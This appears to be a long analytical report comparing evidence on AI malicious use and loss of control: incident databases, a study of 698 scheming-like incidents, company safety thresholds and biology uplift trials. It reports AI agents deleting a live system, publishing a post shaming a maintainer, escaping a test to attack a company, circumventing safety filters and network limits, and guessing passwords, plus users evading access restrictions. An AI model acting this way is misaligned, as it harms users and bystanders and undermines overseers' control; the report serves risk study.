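The result also depends on what counts as one incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who had come to it for support. They estimated that the two matching entries for 2024 described two such conversations, and that the 12 for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025.

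The problem grew sixfold measured in entries and at least 5,000-fold measured in conversations. Some of the 2024 and 2025 entries describe one person, while three from 2025 summarise many cases, one of them drawing on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The jump in conversations may mostly reflect what OpenAI decided to publish.

### The 698 cases of scheming-like behaviour

Searching posts on X, where people share screenshots of what their AI systems have done, turns up many more unintended incidents. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) took this approach in *Scheming in the wild*. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and Mylius also works on the MIT tracker.

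They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also collected "scheming-related" behaviour, which might be only covert or only misaligned. The search had four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI along with a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
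3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 and was told to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. They merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is decent, but the sample is small, and the researchers chose it to include examples of each behaviour.

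Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole rise. The last month's 319 incidents are almost as many as the 346 that Cybernews counted in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their cases.

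Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo. In one of the worse cases, a coding agent deleted a live system holding 2.5 years of students' submissions. In the highest-scoring incident, at 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him.

Bordoloi, a columnist at Sify, criticised both the numbers and the language. He divided 698 by 183,420 to get about 0.4%, and pointed out that the posts had already been selected for strange behaviour, so the rate across all AI use would be tiny. He thought a random sample of ordinary chats would have given better results. He also argued that "scheming" implies a human-like intention, when an agent that deletes files may have misread an instruction or lost track of the conversation. He suggested that the agent in the matplotlib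 case might have had its owner's permission to succeed by any means.

He is right that the study can't give a rate, but his 0.4% isn't one either. Its denominator is the posts that passed a filter, many of which did not report a genuine incident. A random sample of chats would give a rate, although a sample small enough to read by hand could easily miss something that happens once in 100,000 conversations. In the matplotlib case, the agent's owner later published its instructions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded were not explicitly designed to produce the attack. That makes Bordoloi's explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out some other instruction.

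His point about ordinary errors is stronger. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted. A 5 means scheming seems more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The researchers write that the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred", and that poor ability may better explain several of the most harmful cases.

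So the 698 incidents are a mixture of malfunctions and possible early signs of loss of control, in unknown proportions. The 4.9-fold rise is consistent with loss of control starting to follow malicious use, but it could also come from more people using agents, since several popular ones came out during those five months. None of the incidents was a loss of control in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues.

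### What the counts leave out

The number of recorded incidents is roughly the amount of use, times the harms per use, times the share of harms that somebody reports. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes all three. As an invented example, suppose the press covers one in 50 deepfake scams and one in 500 office-software errors. If the record contains 100 scams and 50 errors, malicious use looks twice as common as accidents. The actual totals would be 5,000 scams and 25,000 errors, making accidents five times as common.

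The press is much more interested in some harms than others. Mengesha and colleagues say news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. A fake video of a film star is usually easier to write about than a program that underpays thousands of people by a few dollars. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. The reports also come from a narrow set of sources, since one person compiled about half of them.

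Incident counts depend heavily on the counting method. For example, the OECD's news-based monitor logged the research on 698 cases as one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

Cheap deepfakes are a different problem because they reflect a real change in the world. The News International's *Deepfake fraud goes industrial* quotes Fred Heiding, who studies AI-powered scams at Harvard, as saying that the technology has become so cheap that "almost anyone can use it now". Video, voice and image generators now account for around half of the tracker's incidents. The rise of malicious use in the record may therefore come largely from one technology, so it is risky to expect the same rise in fields where the tools are not yet cheap or good.

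Companies rarely report their own accidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their securities filings. The EU and California require reports of some serious incidents, but the authorities that receive them do not have to publish them.

The gap is probably widest for loss of control, because the strongest agents run inside AI companies first. Only 2% of the tracker's incidents happened before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Yet Mills reported for Axios on 26 September (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many were not public and most had caused no known real-world harm, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. The companies run hundreds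 of thousands of tests or more, so a low failure rate could produce that many incidents. Still, if only one in 100 deserved an entry, that would add hundreds of accidents to a database that had about 1,700 incidents.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Most of the cases come from tests and company documents, and METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe ones.

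Incident records also miss some malicious use, because criminals try not to leave evidence. A victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Even when the fraud is obvious, it is often unclear which tool was used. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. The 2025 espionage campaign became public because the developer noticed it, but no developer is watching when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

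Labelling errors probably matter less for the trend than for the exact shares. Suppose the language model mislabels a fraction *e* of intentional incidents and the same fraction of unintentional ones, and the true intentional share is *s*. The measured share is then *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*. If 10% of labels are wrong, a true rise from 30% to 60% appears as a rise from 34% to 58%. A constant error rate shrinks the trend but cannot create one. A false trend could appear if the error rate changed over time, for example because the model labels intent more accurately in stories about deepfakes than in older stories about algorithms.

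The labels seem to have changed between copies. In August 2026, the tracker classed about 426 incidents (35%) as high risk under the EU's AI Act. In November, it classed roughly 416 (26% of about 1,600) that way. The model must have relabelled some old incidents, unless almost none of those added in between were high risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its model as agreeing with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but according to its main page in November, a systematic validation was not yet complete.

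The public record undercounts both accidents and malicious use, because companies don't disclose some accidents and some attacks go undetected. Nobody has measured either gap well enough to correct the count.

### A forecast from the same record

A statistical model from January 2026 extends the AI Incident Database's trends to 2030. It estimates the total number of incidents and the mix of types separately.

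For the total, it uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events that happen independently. The logarithm of the expected count follows a straight line over time, so the count itself grows by a constant factor each year. Because incidents increased sharply around 2021, the forecasters allowed the line to bend there. In the usual notation, the expected count λ in year *t* satisfies:

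log λ = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)

Here *b* sets the growth rate before 2021, and *b* + *c* sets the rate afterwards.

The model estimates the mix of incidents with logistic regression, which gives the probability that an incident in a given year belongs to each domain. These probabilities add up to 100%. Multiplying a domain's probability by the expected total for that year gives its expected number of incidents.

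Both parts of the model give recent years more weight. The forecasters then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a 90% range. They predict 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030, or growth of about 43% to 62% a year for five years. They expect the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and system safety failures, so they don't expect malfunctions to fade as malicious use grows.

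To test the method, the forecasters trained it on earlier years and used it to predict incidents from 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when incidents surged, but did not beat it in every year. Three years is a short test, and a model built for exponential growth should do well in a surge. The assumption that incidents are independent is doubtful, because one successful scam can inspire hundreds of copies. The model's forecasts also never level off, although growth in AI use eventually must.

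Its main limitation for ordering the risks is that it has no separate class for loss of control. Even if it had one, a regression fitted to a handful of past cases could not predict when agents will be capable enough to cause many more.

The number of reported events moderately supports the second ordering, in which accidents come first and malicious use overtakes them. The support is weak if we measure harm instead, since a few dozen severe malfunctions could outweigh all the fraud. The record is almost no evidence against the first ordering, because most of the accidents that ordering describes would have happened inside companies that did not report them.

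## Company safety thresholds and which were crossed first

The incident record covers harm that has already happened, but AI companies also publish judgments about the harm their models could do. These judgments provide a separate test of the order in which the risks emerge. Most of the safety thresholds that companies say their models have reached concern the help a model could give malicious people.

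### How a threshold policy works

Under a threshold policy, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and decides in advance what safeguards a model with that capability would need. It then tests each new model and adds the safeguards if the model has the capability or the company can't rule it out.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei's Senate testimony. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It repeated the core of that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

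Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the promise conditional when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's reason, given in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace. The company now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it says it might pause in others too. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

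Anthropic's July version has four thresholds:

- Known chemical and biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model can give a well-funded team what it would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists for.
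- Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on a system that has wide access, can act alone and can hide what it does, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI systems replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, robotics or AI itself.

The two weapons thresholds concern malicious use, and the misalignment threshold concerns loss of control. The automated research threshold concerns both. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach it be able to stop state-backed thieves, malicious employees (including the chief executive) and models with dangerous goals. It also warns that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that the other threats develop very quickly.

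OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. Under the original framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could keep developing only those that scored "high" or below.

The two companies' lists have different gaps. OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment, although it says self-improvement could create new challenges for human control. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills but has no threshold for them in its policy. A model could therefore cross a threshold at one company that the other does not have.

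### The crossings so far

| Date | Company and model | Threshold | How firm the judgment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, for known weapons | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| By July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and some earlier models | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Anthropic calls the threat "applicable" |
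| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Declared |
| Not declared by early October 2026 | Any company | Automated AI research | |

The May 2025 date comes from MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic post. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous answers, access rules, and security against model theft. OpenAI described its February 2026 decision in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, and the September one in *Path to Astra*.

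OpenAI had warned of the Critical rating on 7 August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

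Some people thought an OpenAI model had already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also reported that OpenAI might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack, and it rated its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only High.

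The misalignment row is an inference from Anthropic's wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the automated research threat "not applicable" because the model has not crossed that threshold. It calls the misalignment threat "applicable" to both Opus 5 and some earlier models, which suggests that they meet the misalignment threshold.

A change in the rules seems to explain much of this crossing. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in an October Anthropic report that the company's commitments on misalignment would start at a capability threshold its models had not yet reached. The 2026 rewrite gave misalignment its own threshold, which depends partly on how people use a system. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with how developers train its successors or judge their safety.

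### The automated research threshold

Anthropic will consider the automated research threshold met if it determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automation.

"Dramatic" means double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in total. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

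The July revision made clear that AI could double the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Suppose AI keeps progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold (both figures are invented). AI has doubled the rate, since ninefold growth equals two successive threefold gains, but the company is only progressing as fast as before. Anthropic would not count this, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

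Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to show that its models were below its safety threshold, because a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up research by much. Opus 5 beat the highest human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. On one, it made a piece of code 449 times as fast, and a 300-fold improvement corresponds to about 40 hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer show that its models are below the safety threshold.

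The rest is mostly judgment. Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 heavily and thought it was not close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. The company's partly unpublished measures also showed no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February judgment had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That is thin evidence for an important claim, and the respondents were judging whether a machine could do their own jobs.

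Outside checks have been uneven. METR later tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says the findings were consistent with its own low rating for this risk. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card. It argues that companies with large commercial interests in continuing should not certify themselves.

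### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models. Bowman and colleagues called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words, in a report that excluded cases where intentional harm by people plays a central role. The rating therefore separates accidents from malicious use in roughly the same way as the sorting rule.

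The system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, kept the rating at "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

1. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating.
2. It showed no new worrying tendencies. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, it tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to get into a service illegitimately. It did so to finish a user's task. In one case, an earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.
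3. Monitoring found no overtly malicious acts, deliberate underperformance on tests, or long-term deception.

Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the new rating and attributes it to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The new rating was therefore in place before Claude Opus 5.5 came out later in September.

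The everyday monitoring results had hardly changed. Mythos 5.1 also worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic again found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. The model was better than most at completing hidden side tasks undetected, but Anthropic did not think this raised the risk above the August rating. The main change was how much Anthropic trusted its earlier reassurance.

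*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* had questioned that reassurance for an earlier model. It argues that the "very low" rating relied on doubtful measures of behaviour and on AI judges very similar to the model they were judging. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. The paper claims that the card was more reassuring than its evidence justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. The August change shows how quickly incidents outside the usual assessments can alter such a rating, though it doesn't prove the criticism right about Opus 4.8.

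### Do the crossings show that malicious use comes first?

The dates fit that view. Companies strengthened their safeguards over weapons in 2025 and over hacking in early 2026, but as far as anyone outside the companies knows, none has crossed the threshold for automated research. However, the policy writers expected roughly this order and chose the thresholds accordingly. Bowman and colleagues noted that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with "high-stakes human misuse".

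The 2023 policy contained an early threshold for autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, keep running and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing and preparation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the original level of autonomy did not need ASL-3 protection. If Anthropic was right, limited autonomy is less dangerous than limited help with weapons, which supports the view that malicious use comes first. But the change also removed the loss-of-control threshold that models were most likely to reach early.

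Some of the remaining thresholds are harder to reach than others. To cross the known weapons threshold, a model must give a beginner significant help, while to cross the automated research threshold, it must replace a whole research staff or double the pace of progress. The novel weapons threshold is a fairer comparison with automated research because it also requires a model to substitute for top experts. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed neither of these two thresholds, though it was somewhat uncertain about novel weapons, so neither risk has clearly come first where the thresholds are about equally high.

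The standard of proof also differs between the thresholds for malicious use and automated research. Suppose Anthropic's staff thought there was a 30% chance that a model could seriously help a beginner build a known weapon, and a 30% chance that it could double the pace of AI research. They would probably treat the model as over the weapons threshold, because they could not rule that capability out. They would not declare the research threshold met, because the policy requires them to determine that the model has reached it.

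The consequences of declaring each threshold met may explain part of this difference. Anthropic already runs its weapons safeguards, so treating one more model as dangerous changes little. Declaring the research threshold met could require it to submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside review and, in some situations, to delay its models. This makes an early declaration less likely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is hiding a crossing.

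The cyber thresholds are also hard to assign to one class. A model that can break into well-defended systems without help would be valuable to a criminal, and it would also have much of what it needs to escape its developer. OpenAI took precautions against both dangers with Astra. It increased its testing of safeguards, and it also restricted the model's network access and monitored its reasoning for signs of misalignment. Counting the Critical threshold only as evidence that malicious use comes first would leave out OpenAI's concern about misalignment.

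A model can cross a threshold without causing harm. Once it crosses the threshold for known weapons, the risk depends on who wants to use it and whether the safeguards hold. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that they will hold against "continually adaptive attackers", which slightly supports the fourth ordering (adversarial risk throughout). According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months, and it revised its assessment of known weapons for the worse.

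Anthropic's ratings of the risk that remains after safeguards bear more directly on which risk dominates than the order in which thresholds were crossed. In July, it rated the risk from known weapons as low but not negligible, and the risk from misalignment as very low. By September it rated both as low. Malicious use was therefore rated one step higher at first, but the gap closed within weeks. "Low" could cover a tenfold difference in probability, so the two risks may still be far apart. The two assessments worsened for different reasons, so they are not good evidence that a single gain in capability was raising both risks.

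The crossings weakly support the first ordering, in which malicious use comes before loss of control. The weapons crossings fit it best, but they were precautionary judgments about a lower threshold. The cyber crossings fit the third ordering at least as well, because the same skill increases both risks. The crossings don't really test the second ordering, since these policies deal with catastrophes and leave out most of the malfunctions that filled the early incident record.

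## Biological weapons and the trials of how much AI helps

Biological weapons were the main example in the 2023 Senate forecast of severe malicious use, and AI companies strengthened their safeguards against them in 2025. Researchers have tried to measure AI's "uplift" in biology, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. They have found large uplift on written tests, mixed results in planning exercises, and modest uplift at best in the one large laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025.

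### Test scores

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. About three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 biology novices worked on problems from eight collections, including the virology test. Ten alternated between using AI and using only the internet, and the other 47 did one or the other. Novices were about four times as accurate with AI. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Nearly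 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored only 28%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not using the models to their full capability.

A high test score can be a misleading guide to the ability to plan a project. The question writer has already worked out what to ask, put it in the right terms and supplied the relevant facts. Someone planning a project has to do all of that alone, with nobody to check the answers. Test material can also be too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, notes that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

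### Planning studies

In a planning study, people write out how they would carry out a project, and experts usually grade the plans. RAND, an American research organisation, published one in January 2024 that found no statistically significant uplift from AI, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. Anthropic later ran trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. However, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one unusually able person could change the result.

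Anthropic described more ambitious exercises in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Participants generally used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using AI, and each team planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

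The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, whereas the teams took 16 hours. The exercise did not measure the time saved, because it compared specialists with non-specialists, not teams with and without AI.

In another exercise, five teams of three people planned a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

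Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true, because a well-funded team could gain a lot from a model that still can't replace the best specialists. Experts who tested the model said it tended to propose needlessly complex designs, was too optimistic at first, and occasionally made errors that would be catastrophic if nobody caught them. It was more useful to people with more expertise, which supports the earlier point that people who already have some skill will probably benefit first.

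Planning studies can overstate how much AI helps with laboratory work, because graders can check whether a plan contains the right steps but not whether its writer could carry them out. Language models are also very good at producing text that looks right. The studies can also understate the help, since a written plan does not capture how someone in a laboratory can show the model a failed experiment and try again.

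### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of whether AI helps novices do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

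The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

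| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the groups differed by one person, which could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its lead in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but met it among those who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

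Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help.

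### What the interval excludes

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. By this estimate, AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

For example, suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task using only the internet. With AI, the best guess is that 28 would succeed, with an interval from about 15 to 52. AI might therefore make no difference, lower the success rate, or more than double it, but a fivefold or tenfold increase is very unlikely. The model gives about an 86% chance that AI helps at least a little.

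Active Site interprets the result similarly. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, it writes that the main result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect", and that there were signs of modest help on individual tasks.

The interval applies only to novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not estimate the worst case well. The trial also left out steps an attacker would have to take, including getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. If those are the main obstacles, AI might make less difference to a real attack than it did in the trial. It might make more difference to someone with a year to practise or existing laboratory skills.

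### Would newer models help more?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest thing is a new analysis of the 2025 trial by researchers at SecureBio and RAND.

One explanation for the weak result was that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set before starting the hands-on work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) completed the task. That made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

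Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many participants requested the right materials along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41% (12 of 29). Wrong advice from the models therefore seems to explain part of the weak result. But 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the hands-on work.

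Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They think future trials could show greater uplift, and they are probably right.

But better advice on one step doesn't make a model a good supervisor. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked five AI agents to choose the next step in 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. These were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent may have lost marks for a different but sensible choice. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they were not using. Weakness at choosing the next step would matter more to a novice than to an expert, who can make these decisions without help.

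The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, according to METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior researchers. If new trials take as long, the models they test will usually be out of date by the time the results appear.

### Has anyone tried it?

As of November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, in which AI materially helped. Some cases are worrying, but the intent behind them is unclear.

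Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In all five, people got around the company's regional restrictions or otherwise hid who they were. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. Without evidence of intent, these cases don't count as malicious use under the sorting rule.

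The amount of help the models gave varied. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, which mostly helped with clerical work, data analysis and study design. In another, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Two projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds. One platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

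Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also called for limiting access to researchers who are trusted. Anthropic had already launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

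Ordinary chatbot users have also asked about biological weapons and sometimes received instructions. OpenAI banned several accounts for this but did not alert the authorities, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. People familiar with the conversations said it was unclear whether the users were making real attempts or testing what the chatbots would say.

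The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports that researchers have documented at least five cases in which lone extremists consulted a chatbot before an attack. Police in Montreal allege that a teenager they arrested in August used AI to potentially plan a school attack, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). These cases weaken the objection Amodei suggests, that people who want to do harm may not use models to do it, but they don't show that such people would choose biological weapons or succeed with them.

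### A small risk, or a rare and severe one

The absence of an attack could mean that the risk is small, or that attacks are rare but could be very severe. If attacks are rare, we can learn little from even three years without one. For example, if the chance of an attack is 2% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of three years without one is 0.98³, or about 94%.

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of three quiet years |
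|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 2% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% |

Three years without an attack are fairly good evidence against a 50% yearly chance of one, but almost no evidence against a 2% chance. Someone who initially thought 2% and 0.1% were equally likely should still give the 2% figure a probability of about 49% after those three years. If the yearly chance were 2%, the probability of seeing no attack would fall below 5% only after 149 years.

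If an attack would kill a million people, a 2% yearly chance means 20,000 expected deaths a year, while a 0.1% chance means 1,000. But AI is responsible only for the risk it adds. It accounts for half of the 20,000 expected deaths if the yearly chance would have been 1% without it.

Even a large uplift in the laboratory might add less risk than it seems to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. The predicted increase is presumably smaller than fivefold because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles. The 2025 trial makes a fivefold uplift very unlikely for the models it tested, but there is no similar evidence about the 2026 models.

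Mid-2025 models probably added little to the risk from novices. A rare but severe attack by a well-funded team using 2026 models without safeguards is much harder to rule out, because the evidence comes from exercises on paper and suggests that the models help substantially.

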